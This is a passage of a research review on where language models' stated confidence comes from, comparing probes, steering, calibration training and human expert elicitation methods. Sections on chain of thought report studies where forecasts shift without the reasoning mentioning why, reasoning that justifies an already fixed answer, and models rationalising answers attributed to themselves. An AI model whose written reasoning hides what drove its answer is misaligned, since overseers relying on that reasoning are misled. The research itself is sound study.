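Their steering experiments are more informative. On mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45%. Steering the model in one direction lowered this to 18%, and steering it in the other raised it to 86%. The researchers then used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy from its activations in a run where it answered without stating its confidence, and steered its stated confidence towards that estimate. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The activations therefore contained information about accuracy that the model's ordinary ratings did not fully reflect.

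However, the researchers got high and low ratings for the same question by using 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. The resulting direction might partly represent an instruction to sound confident, just as Ruth could say "90%" in a job interview without feeling any surer. These ratings were also about whether the model *could* answer a question, whereas Kumaran's were about an answer it had already given.

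### Components that inflate the number

If a model has better information about its accuracy than its ratings suggest, something may distort the rating as the model produces it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts responsible in two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, kept the rest of the text the same, and measured how the rating changed.

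The effect varied, and the researchers concentrated on cases where the model was highly confident in a wrong answer but became much less confident when shown the correct one. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured high numbers, such as 85, over low ones, such as 15, just before producing its rating. They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference.

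Keeping only the 3,000 most important of the model's more than 500,000 connections reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers. In Qwen, the main components were in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model. In Llama, they ran from the middle layers to the end. The main components were largely the same across different sets of questions.

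Steering these components in Qwen reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of trivia questions from 0.49 to 0.11. In Llama, replacing their activity with an average reduced ECE from 0.57 to 0.02. But a model can also get a low ECE by stating its average accuracy every time, so these reductions don't show that either model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers also found the components in cases they chose because the correct answer lowered confidence, so other kinds of overconfidence may have other causes.

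Even if a model's late layers write the confidence number, they could be using a signal stored earlier. In the previous section's Gemma experiments, the rating colon seemed to get the signal from the line break about halfway through the model's layers. Later layers could then turn that signal into a number and inflate it, as a badly adjusted bathroom scale adds two kilos to everyone's weight. The stated number would be inflated but would still depend on the stored signal.

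It is also compatible with a model that works out its confidence only on request, since that model must also write its number at the end. Zhao and colleagues tested the components by changing their activity at the final token, so their test doesn't show where the information was before it reached those components. To find out, researchers could combine the two methods in one model, replacing the activation at the line break and checking whether the late components respond as they do when someone changes the answer. They would also need to check whether those components still respond to the answer when nothing can reach them through the line break.

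### Rating an answer that somebody supplies

Researchers can also learn what a rating measures without looking inside the model, by changing the answer and seeing how the rating changes. Kim and Kang (2026) did this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, using five open models and four sets of questions. They put an answer where the model would have written its guess, without revealing who had produced it, and had the model write only the probability that the answer was correct.

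On a scale from 0 to 1, a correct answer received on average only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two answers received the same rating in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received a higher rating in 22%.

The wording of a correct answer could matter more. On trivia questions, models gave the standard form of an answer 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were right. This is as if Ruth were surer of "the United Kingdom" than of "the UK". The standard form was usually closer to what the models wrote, so familiar wording may have raised their confidence. Kelley and Lindsay's participants similarly became surer of "Hickok" after reading the name in a list.

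The models' confidence did depend on the answer, even though it differed little between right and plausible wrong answers. When Kim and Kang supplied the answer to a different question, average confidence was only 0.18. They could test a plausible wrong answer only on questions that another model had got wrong, so these comparisons leaned towards harder questions. This may partly explain the small margin, since a person who doesn't know the capital of Australia has little reason to rate Canberra above Sydney.

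Seo and colleagues' claim that stated confidence is largely independent of the answer fits these results if it applies to plausible answers. The rating could depend mainly on the question and on whether the answer is of the right kind. If the question asked for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "Sydney" would then get similar ratings, while a composer's name would get a low one. Such a rating would do little to help users catch plausible wrong answers, which are the hardest mistakes to notice.

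On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The model may have chosen its answer because it found it the most plausible, which would also explain the extra confidence. Kim and Kang cite an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that avoids this problem by changing only the apparent source of the answer. Chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, which looks more like rationalisation.

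### Token probabilities depend on context too

If stated confidence is a doubtful guide to truth, researchers might prefer to calculate confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But Kim and Kang's main finding is that these probabilities also depend on how they are measured. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when calculating the answer's probability.

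| How the researchers measured confidence | Average AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, after only the question | 0.57 |
| Token probabilities, after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |

A researcher who calculated the token probabilities after the bare question would conclude that stated confidence was the better guide, but one who used the original prompt would usually conclude that the token probabilities were. Changing from the bare question to the original prompt also raised the average probability of the answer's tokens from 0.15 to 0.73, which makes a large difference to any measure of calibration.

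Most of the change came from the instructions. When the prompt is only the question, a model may be likely to begin with "The capital of Australia is", which makes "Canberra" an improbable first word even if the model would name no other city. "Canberra" is a more likely first word when the prompt asks for a short guess. The probability therefore depends partly on how the model is likely to phrase its reply. This is a reason to calculate it under the prompt that produced the answer, although even then it does not directly measure whether the answer is true.

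The problem is probably smaller for Kumaran's comparison, at least in the models that answered without reasoning. Those models chose between labelled options, and the probabilities came from the point where they made that choice. When Kim and Kang used multiple-choice questions, changing the context altered the difference in AUROC between the two measures by only 0.043 on average, and never changed which measure better separated right answers from wrong ones.

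### Numbers that barely change

Some ratings contain almost no information about truth or commitment because they are nearly always the same. On one set of difficult questions in Kumaran's study, more than 98% of Gemma 4's numerical ratings were 100, so 100 was its default number. But when the model rated the same kind of questions by choosing one of ten phrases, its ratings helped predict which answers it would withhold. The response scale can therefore produce a default number even when the model has a more informative signal.

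Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found something similar in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. Gemma gave the highest level of confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got 57% of them right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, slightly better than chance. A probe on a middle layer at the end of the answer reached 0.84.

Cacioli then trained the model to state confidence that matched how often it got a question right in ten attempts. The planned version failed because nearly all its training examples had high confidence, so the model had few examples of when to give a low number. A version Cacioli devised after this failure raised the AUROC to 0.77 on new questions, but the trained model mostly gave either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Training may have connected the rating to information the model already had, or taught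 the model a new way to judge questions. Either way, the constant number it gave before training did not show that its activations lacked useful information.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models, including several of the most capable ones available in mid-2026. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers about happiness, and the models had to match each answer to its author's age and sex. The models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%. Each model's ratings varied much less, with standard deviations between 5 and 13 points. Within a model, the correlation between confidence and being right was weakly positive at best (+0.12), and it was negative for three models.

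Lee concludes that confidence is more a trait of the model than a signal about the answer. For example, DeepSeek V4 was about 88% confident on average but got only 23% of the matches right when it had no information about where the texts came from. However, the study gives only limited evidence that models have a default confidence number they give regardless of the question, because detecting one requires many different questions and the study used only three texts. The models saw these texts hundreds of times, in different orders and with slightly different instructions, so even a model with a precise signal for each text would have had little reason to vary its ratings.

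### Could an outsider do as well?

Comparing a model with an outside observer can help show whether its ratings draw on private information, but most researchers who have tried this studied self-reports about something other than confidence.

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that a model predicted itself better than another model with the same information could. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept this as evidence of privileged access, which an outsider lacks. But they point out that the ability came from extra training, and that the model might be simulating what it would do. Similarly, Ruth could try to name the capital of Canada and predict from that whether she would get it right, without consulting any separate record of what she knows.

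Song and colleagues found that models estimated their own temperature setting no better than other models estimated it. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked to write a "crazy" sentence about an elephant and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. The actual setting affected their reports much less than the prompt did. They seem to have based their estimates on the style of the sentence, which any reader could judge.

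Singh and colleagues re-examined two other kinds of evidence, including an experiment that tested whether a model could learn from examples to sort sentences into two groups. The original researchers had defined the groups by the model's activations, and they took its success as a sign that it had access to those activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the model's initial representation of the words. When Singh and colleagues used groups that no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common group.

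The other evidence comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey (2026) added patterns representing particular concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the added concept about 20% of the time. Someone who saw only the text could not have known about the change. But the model might have detected something unusual without recognising that its own activations had changed. Singh and colleagues tested this in four other models by using the text alone to push them towards a concept. The models often wrongly reported an intervention on their activations.

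| Study | What the model reports on | Result | About confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Its own behaviour | Better than another model, after training | No |
| Song and colleagues | Its temperature setting | No better than other models | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Groups based on its activations | A classifier using only the input did at least as well | No |
| Lindsey | Concepts added to its activations | Sometimes correct | No |
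| Singh and colleagues | Whether someone changed its activations | Often confused with the effects of a prompt | No |

These results don't show whether a model has privileged access to its confidence. The experiments on Gemma are more relevant because they changed the model's activations while leaving its visible answer alone. Its confidence ratings still changed, so they depend partly on internal states that a reader of the text can't see. This meets two of Lindsey's conditions for introspection: the report depends on the internal state, and the influence does not pass through the model's own written output.

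Lindsey also requires the report to be accurate and to come from an internal representation of the state being reported. Accuracy is harder to judge here because it depends on what the rating measures. If Kumaran is right, a model asked for the chance that its answer is correct may instead report its readiness to commit, and do so fairly accurately.

A confidence rating can be useful without involving introspection. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical view that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. When Ruth is asked how sure she is, she may think about Australian cities rather than her own mind. A model could likewise evaluate its answer again, and an outsider who knew as much geography might rate the answer equally well.

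Researchers could test confidence directly by having a second model of similar ability rate Gemma's answers, then comparing how well its ratings and Gemma's own predict which answers are right and which Gemma will withhold. On Kumaran's account, Gemma is more likely to have an advantage in predicting what it will withhold than in predicting what is right, because the second model can judge an answer about the capital of Australia just as well but has no access to Gemma's readiness to commit to it.

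## Does a model's written reasoning produce its probability or justify it?

Language models often write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. A forecasting model may write a page about several news reports and then say 70%. It may already have been going to say 70% before it started writing, even though a reader would assume that the reasoning led to the number. In that case the reasoning only justifies the number, much as people in the choice blindness experiments justified choices they had not made.

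### Forecasts with the reasoning left out

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this on two models that the company Eternis had trained to forecast, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. A typical question was which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper facing a terrorism charge. Most prompts included some background and about five news articles. The model had to write its reasoning, a short answer, and the probability that the answer was right. It was therefore rating its own answer, as Ruth does with Canberra, rather than estimating the chance of an event that somebody else had named.

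To find out what the reasoning contributed, the researchers used *forced answering*. They ended the prompt with an empty reasoning block and the marker that opens the answer, so the larger model had to answer without reasoning first. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the questions ranked in the same order by average confidence with and without reasoning.

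| Question set | Rank correlation of confidence | Forced answer matches the usual reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

Average confidence was about the same with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main set and by less on the other two. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

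The researchers also checked whether reasoning helps more when the model is torn between answers. They measured how widely its probability was spread over possible answers before it reasoned, using *entropy*:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of each answer. If all the probability is on Canberra, *H* is 0. If Canberra has 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, it is 0.61. They then divided the main set into thirds.

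| Spread of answers before reasoning | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

The table shows that reasoning made little difference to accuracy in any group. Sarfati and colleagues say that it helps in the middle group and barely helps in the high one, but the gain is four points in both. Each group has about 100 questions, so four points is about four questions.

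They conclude that the model has largely fixed its forecast before it starts to reason. The 67% match may understate how fixed the forecast is, because even two sets of runs with reasoning wouldn't always match each other. The smaller model gave its most common answer in only 66% of runs at the least random setting and 30% at the most random. Some of the larger model's mismatches could therefore be due to chance rather than reasoning.

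However, a forecast that exists before the reasoning may still have been formed after the request for one. The prompt's opening instructions ask for a probability before the model reaches the question. With an empty reasoning block, the model can also work out its confidence after writing its answer, when it must give a number. Forced answering shows that the model can reach much the same confidence without writing out its reasoning, but it can't distinguish a stored signal from a quick reconstruction.

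### Removing an article and inserting a false one

If the reasoning produces the forecast, evidence that changes the forecast should also change the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on the smaller model by removing one news article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons across 354 questions. The stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between runs of the original prompt.

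Sarfati and colleagues call these 107 cases "stealth influence", which makes them sound more deceptive than they may be. The model never saw the missing article, so it could not be expected to mention it. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and sequences of characters, so they could miss a small but important edit, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely".

Some of the cases may also be due to chance, in which case the article had no effect for the reasoning to reveal. The researchers averaged the stated probability over three runs of each prompt. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 5.3 points (6.5 × √(2/3)). About 35% of comparisons would then differ by more than five points even if removing the article did nothing. The researchers found such differences in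 460 of 1,303 comparisons, also 35%. The test therefore depends heavily on how much the model's ratings vary from run to run.

Inserting false evidence gave a very different result. For each of 489 questions, the researchers had one of Anthropic's Claude models write a misleading article and added it to the prompt. The same model then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned the article.

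| Response to the false article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Forecast moved and the reasoning mentioned the article | 81.2% |
| Forecast moved and the reasoning didn't mention it | 2.5% |
| Reasoning mentioned the article but the forecast resisted it | 14.7% |

The misleading article easily swayed the model's answer, but the model cited it as its source. Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing the 23% directly with the low rate of unacknowledged influence here, because the two tests count different things. An article written to mislead is also likely to stand out more than any one of five ordinary reports.

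Even if a model openly cites the false article, that doesn't show that its reasoning changed the forecast. The article could have moved the forecast as soon as the model read it, and the model could then have cited it as justification. Researchers could check by inserting the same article and making the model answer immediately, without written reasoning. If the forecast moved just as far, the written reasoning would accurately describe an effect the article had already had.

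### A better-calibrated number from the activations

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on the smaller model's activations to predict whether its answer would be right. The best probe, which used activations from near the end of the reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76.

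The researchers take this as a sign that the model's overconfidence is a failure to report what it knows about itself. But the probe and the model's stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, so the probe's advantage could come entirely from its training. It learned from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, which could have taught it how often a given internal state goes with a right answer. When the model said 93%, it was right about 70% of the time, and when it said 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Anyone with that record could correct the model's numbers without looking inside it.

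The evidence of unreported information is better for GLM-4.5-Air, a model from Zhipu AI. A probe of the model had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the model's stated confidence. The probe still did better after the researchers excluded runs in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. In a smaller GLM model, the probe's advantage could have been due to chance once they excluded runs that gave away the answer.

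When articles were added or removed, the output of the same kind of probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of all cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", but its output and the stated probability both depend on the model's activations, so we would expect them to move together whether or not the reasoning conceals anything.

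The team had a stake in these results. Some members work at Eternis, which built the forecasting models, and the others work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Goodfire's AI agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the authors say they reviewed the agent's designs and findings.

### Longer reasoning can make the number more informative

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that reasoning greatly improved the stated confidence of DeepSeek R1-32B, a general reasoning model. They asked it 270 questions, mostly on facts and mathematics, and controlled how long it reasoned. If it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The table compares no reasoning with about 200 tokens of reasoning.

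| Questions | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, 200 tokens | AUROC of confidence, none | AUROC, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 55% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Facts | 51% | 53% | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | 27% | 56% | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The fact questions matter most here because accuracy hardly changed, but the model's stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. So the reasoning seems to have helped produce the probability, even if it did little to produce the answer.

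Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to read out, and must explore possible answers in writing before it can judge them. The results of their own comparison method count against this. They had DeepSeek answer each question ten times without reasoning, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and used the entropy of the groups to measure uncertainty. This *semantic entropy* had an AUROC of 0.88, so the model's uncertainty was already present in the probabilities behind its short answers, although a single short answer couldn't show it. Podolak and Verma also didn't examine the activations, which might contain a signal that the model doesn't report. In the previous section, a probe found a good signal inside a small Gemma model even though the model gave nearly every answer the highest rating.

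They also tested whether another model could recover DeepSeek's confidence from its written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read the reasoning and estimated which answer DeepSeek would give. With the longest reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as DeepSeek's own ratings did (AUROC 0.84 against 0.85). Most of the useful information in those ratings could therefore have come from the written reasoning. But the prompt had told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and in one published example it wrote "My confidence is high" before giving 95%. In such cases GPT-4o-mini could have read the confidence directly from the text, whether or not the reasoning had produced it.

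Training may explain why reasoning changed DeepSeek's confidence so much more than the forecaster's. Eternis trained its models on questions that asked for a probability, so they may have learned to produce a suitable number directly from a question and some articles. DeepSeek may have needed to write down rival answers first to have a basis for its number. The studies also measured different things, and a confidence rating can become better at separating right answers from wrong ones without its average changing much.

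### Some answers need the steps

A sum with several steps is a good test of whether reasoning can produce an answer, because the model may be unable to work it out in one go. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models problems such as:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

The models wrote that B = 5, then that A = 1 + 5, and then that A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and position in the text to read the values of A and B from the activations. In a version of Qwen, the best probe before the reasoning began read A correctly in 18% of problems and B in 51%. During the reasoning, the best probes read both correctly nearly every time.

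A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, so Kudo and colleagues also replaced activations with those from a different problem. Doing this in the later reasoning steps could change the model's answer to the one for the other problem, while doing it in the original problem statement had little effect. The model was therefore using its written steps to reach the answer, rather than just copying out one it had found earlier.

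These were artificial problems, and the researchers had shown the models examples of the steps to write. They also studied the models' answers, not their confidence. Reaching 70% confidence involves no intermediate result like "B = 5", so a model could need its written reasoning to find an answer but not to judge how likely that answer is to be right.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) directly compared easier and harder questions. Sarfati and Boppana worked on both papers, so this isn't independent support for the forecasting results. The researchers studied a much larger DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used one set of multiple-choice questions that mostly required recall and another that required graduate-level science. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways: with a probe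 on its activations, by forcing it to answer, and by having a second model read the text so far.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering did well from the start, while the text-reading model could name the answer only later. On the harder science questions, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text-reading model's. For DeepSeek, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller drop.

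Difficulty also depends on the model. When smaller versions of DeepSeek answered the same recall questions, the probe was less able to predict their answers at the start. A large model may recall a fact that a small one has to work out.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues to deliberate in writing after becoming confident of its answer. But they told the reader to name an option only if the text had already indicated one, so the reader was bound to lag behind the model's confidence whenever the written reasoning left its conclusion to the end. Continued deliberation can also be a real check, even when the answer stays the same. In one of their examples, DeepSeek was 90% confident of an answer that was right for Python 2, then identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer. Had the question been about Python 2, the same check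 would have left the answer unchanged and might have looked performative.

The researchers expected the model to hesitate less in its writing when the probe showed steady confidence. Moments of reconsideration, sudden realisation or backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the others. Such moments were therefore about twice as common in the less confident responses, which is weaker evidence than the researchers need for their claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large changes in belief. They also found that changes in the probe did not consistently come before or after changes of mind in the text.

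Forecasting questions can be hard because the model's articles lack a necessary fact, which longer reasoning can't supply. In Sarfati and colleagues' tests, the smaller forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when its articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. When an article does mention the answer, the model has little to work out. The forecaster may therefore settle on its forecast early for both easy and hard questions, because few of them have steps like those in Kudo and colleagues' sums.

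### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model's confidence before it reasons may refer to its chance of solving the problem, and its confidence afterwards to the chance that one particular answer is right. *CALIBER* draws this distinction and uses it in training. If a model solves a problem in seven runs out of ten, *CALIBER* trains its confidence before reasoning towards 70% in every run, and its confidence afterwards towards 100% in the seven successful runs and 0% in the other three.

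They also tried swapping the two targets. On the three question sets that differed from the training problems, both models were better calibrated with the matched targets. On problems like those in training, the larger model was better calibrated with matched targets, but the smaller one did slightly better with swapped targets (an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028).

Swapping probably does more harm to the second rating, because training a model towards 70% after every answer teaches it to ignore whether that answer is one of the failures. A model can still learn the first rating from the result of a single run, although this target is noisier, because a rating of 70% minimises the average squared error when the model knows only the problem.

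The difference between the two ratings also weakens Sarfati and colleagues' case that reasoning leaves confidence unchanged. Suppose a forecaster gets a question right in seven runs out of ten, with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, it says 70% every time. With reasoning, it says 91% in the seven runs where it is right and 21% in the three where it is wrong. Its average is

(7 × 91% + 3 × 21%) / 10 = 70%.

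The averages are identical, although reasoning has made each rating much more useful. If the same happened on every question, the rank correlation would be 1. Sarfati and colleagues compared averages over ten runs, so their rank correlation of 0.90 doesn't rule out the possibility that reasoning makes individual ratings much more useful.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning has a smaller effect than in this example. In the 8-billion-parameter forecaster, a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76, roughly the same as the model's stated confidence after reasoning. In the smaller model trained with *CALIBER*, most of the confidence rating was also set before reasoning began. On unfamiliar questions, reasoning raised that model's confidence by an average of only 5 percentage points when its answer was right, and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was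 wrong.

### What a calibration reward rewards

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding right answers and nothing else. The model then has no incentive to state its confidence accurately, since a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. If *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

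1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer, and

−*q*² for a wrong one.

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. With *p* at 0.7, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and rating it at 0%.

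Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward (62% against 63%), but its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty after giving its answer and before giving its rating. To find out whether the training or the analysis had improved its calibration, the researchers tested each with and without the other.

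| Reward in training | Written analysis of uncertainty | ECE, training task | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Right answers and calibration | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Right answers and calibration | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The analysis helped in every case, but the reward made a much larger difference. The model trained for calibration kept most of its advantage even when the researchers told it not to discuss its uncertainty, though it still reasoned about the question itself.

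In another test, the researchers kept an answer fixed and had the model write several new analyses of it. The ratings usually differed little, and averaging them improved calibration only slightly. If the model had worked out the number afresh in each analysis, we might have expected more variation. The question, the earlier reasoning and the answer seem to have largely determined the rating, while the analysis refined it. As with people, though, stable ratings don't show that the model had stored a number.

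Before this kind of training, "70%" may be little more than the sort of number people write after an answer. Afterwards, it is closer to an estimate of success, because training rewarded the model more when its numbers matched its results. Sarfati and colleagues promised their model this same reward, minus 1, in their forecasting prompts, so its ratings may have a similar origin. But the reward depends only on the number and the outcome. A model can earn it by reading out a stored signal, by working out its confidence on request, or partly by learning a sensible default. *CALIBER* trained a 30-billion-parameter model to give only a rating before it reasoned. The model's ECE on mathematics was an excellent 0.023, but its AUROC was only 0.51. A default number close to the model's average accuracy would give scores like these.

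## How should probabilities be elicited from experts and forecasters?

The best way to ask an expert for a probability depends partly on where the number comes from. If an analyst already has a judgement about whether a government will fall by Christmas, the interviewer should avoid changing it. If she forms one when asked, the interviewer's questions affect how she does it, so they should help her use what she knows.

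Interviewers rarely know whether an expert is reporting a stored judgement or reconstructing one, so the table gives advice for both cases. "Tested" means that experiments have compared the practice with an alternative. "Inference" means that the advice follows from findings about memory and judgement, but may not work as well as those findings suggest.

| Decision | If she already has a judgement | If she works it out when asked | Basis |
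|---|---|---|---|
| When to ask | At once | After she has studied the evidence | Tested on eyewitnesses, inference for forecasters |
| What to show first | Nothing that might change it | The evidence, but not other people's numbers | Mostly inference |
| How to word and divide the question | Matters less, but can still affect the number she gives | Matters a lot, so try more than one version | Effects tested, remedy is inference |
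| Whether to ask for reasons | May change a judgement that was already good | Ask for reasons against her answer | Tested on quiz questions |
| Whether to ask twice | Helps only if she converts a signal into a number with some noise | Can also bring in new considerations | Tested on factual estimates |
| How finely to record the number | As finely as she gives it | As finely as she gives it | Tested on forecasts |

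### When to ask and what to show first

A judgement can fade or change, so it is best to record it as soon as possible. Police should ask a witness how sure she is straight after the lineup, because an early rating partly protects her later reports from the influence of feedback. A forecaster should write down her forecast before the outcome is known, since she may misremember it afterwards. Other people can then see what she thought at the time, even if she forgets the figure.

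An analyst who has never considered whether a particular coalition government will fall gains little from giving a probability at once. Her estimate will probably be better after she reads about the coalition, its recent votes and how often similar governments have fallen. If she might already have a view, the interviewer can ask for one probability before she reads and another afterwards, and keep both.

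Each expert should give an estimate before hearing anyone else's. Suppose five experts make errors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If their errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces the standard deviation to 6.7 points. If they all hear the chair's estimate first and their errors then correlate at 0.6, averaging reduces it only to 12.4 points, which is little better than a single expert's 15.

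### One question through SHELF and IDEA

Suppose a government will lose its budget vote if more than 12 of its own members rebel, and a bank asks a group of experts how many will. The bank could use an established procedure such as the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) or the IDEA protocol.

The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Tony O'Hagan developed SHELF, a method for eliciting judgements from experts. According to the University of Sheffield's *Approaching uncertainty*, the organisers collect the relevant evidence, and the experts then make their judgements independently before sharing them. NICE DSU's *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* adapts SHELF to estimate how long patients will live. It adds training in probability judgements and a practice exercise.

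SHELF offers several ways to obtain each expert's private judgement. In the quartile method, the facilitator asks our analyst for a number of rebels that is as likely to be too high as too low, and she says 9. He then asks her to split the possibilities above 9 into two equally likely parts, and she splits them at 13. She splits the possibilities below 9 at 6. She therefore thinks there is a 50% chance of more than 9 rebels and a 25% chance of more than 13. Software can fit a curve to these answers, but a straight line is close enough here. Since 12 is three-quarters of the way from 9 to 13, her chance of more than 12 rebels is about

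0.50 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.31.

A forecaster who has not been asked for the chance that the government will lose may never have thought of 31%. The figure still follows from what she believes about the number of rebels.

The experts then compare their judgements and discuss why they differ. In the main protocol on the SHELF website, the group finishes by agreeing on a single set of probabilities, which should be what a rational impartial observer might believe after hearing the discussion. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) explains this concept. The group might agree on a 38% probability of more than 12 rebels. Nobody can have had that number stored in memory, because it represents what an imaginary observer might believe after a discussion that has only just finished.

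*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to use IDEA, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". For a probability, each expert privately investigates the question and gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best estimate. Asking for the extremes first encourages experts to think about how the vote could go either way before they settle on a number. The experts then see each other's estimates and discuss them. Each makes a new private estimate, and the facilitator averages the new estimates. The table gives invented best estimates of the chance that the government will lose.

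| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 20% | 35% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 44% |
| After discussion | 35% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 45% |

Perhaps A hadn't heard that three members had promised to rebel, and E had counted one of them twice. Or both may have felt uncomfortable being so far from the others. We can't tell which from the numbers alone, so the facilitator should ask the experts what changed their minds.

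In both IDEA and SHELF, the evidence, training and discussion help experts build a judgement. Writing down a private estimate also helps, because an expert may not have had a figure in mind until she had to write one. The record then protects her judgement from pressure by louder colleagues and from her own misremembering. IDEA adds protection by keeping the final estimates private. SHELF instead has the group settle its disagreements, which may produce a better-argued answer but gives persuasive members more influence.

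SHELF's developers say on their website that an untrained facilitator who carefully follows the documentation should be able to carry out a competent elicitation. For most choices within procedures like these, there is little direct evidence that one option produces better numbers than another.

### Weighting experts by their results

Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical method, lets experts disagree and can weight them unequally. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, such as how many members rebelled in earlier votes. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible answers into four ranges, and over many questions the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

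If *N* is the number of questions, *sᵢ* the share of true answers that fell into range *i* and *pᵢ* the share that should have, the mismatch is

2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*).

The calibration score is roughly the probability that chance alone would give an expert with accurate ranges a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. Here are two imaginary experts after ten questions.

| True answers in the four ranges | Mismatch | Calibration score |
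|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

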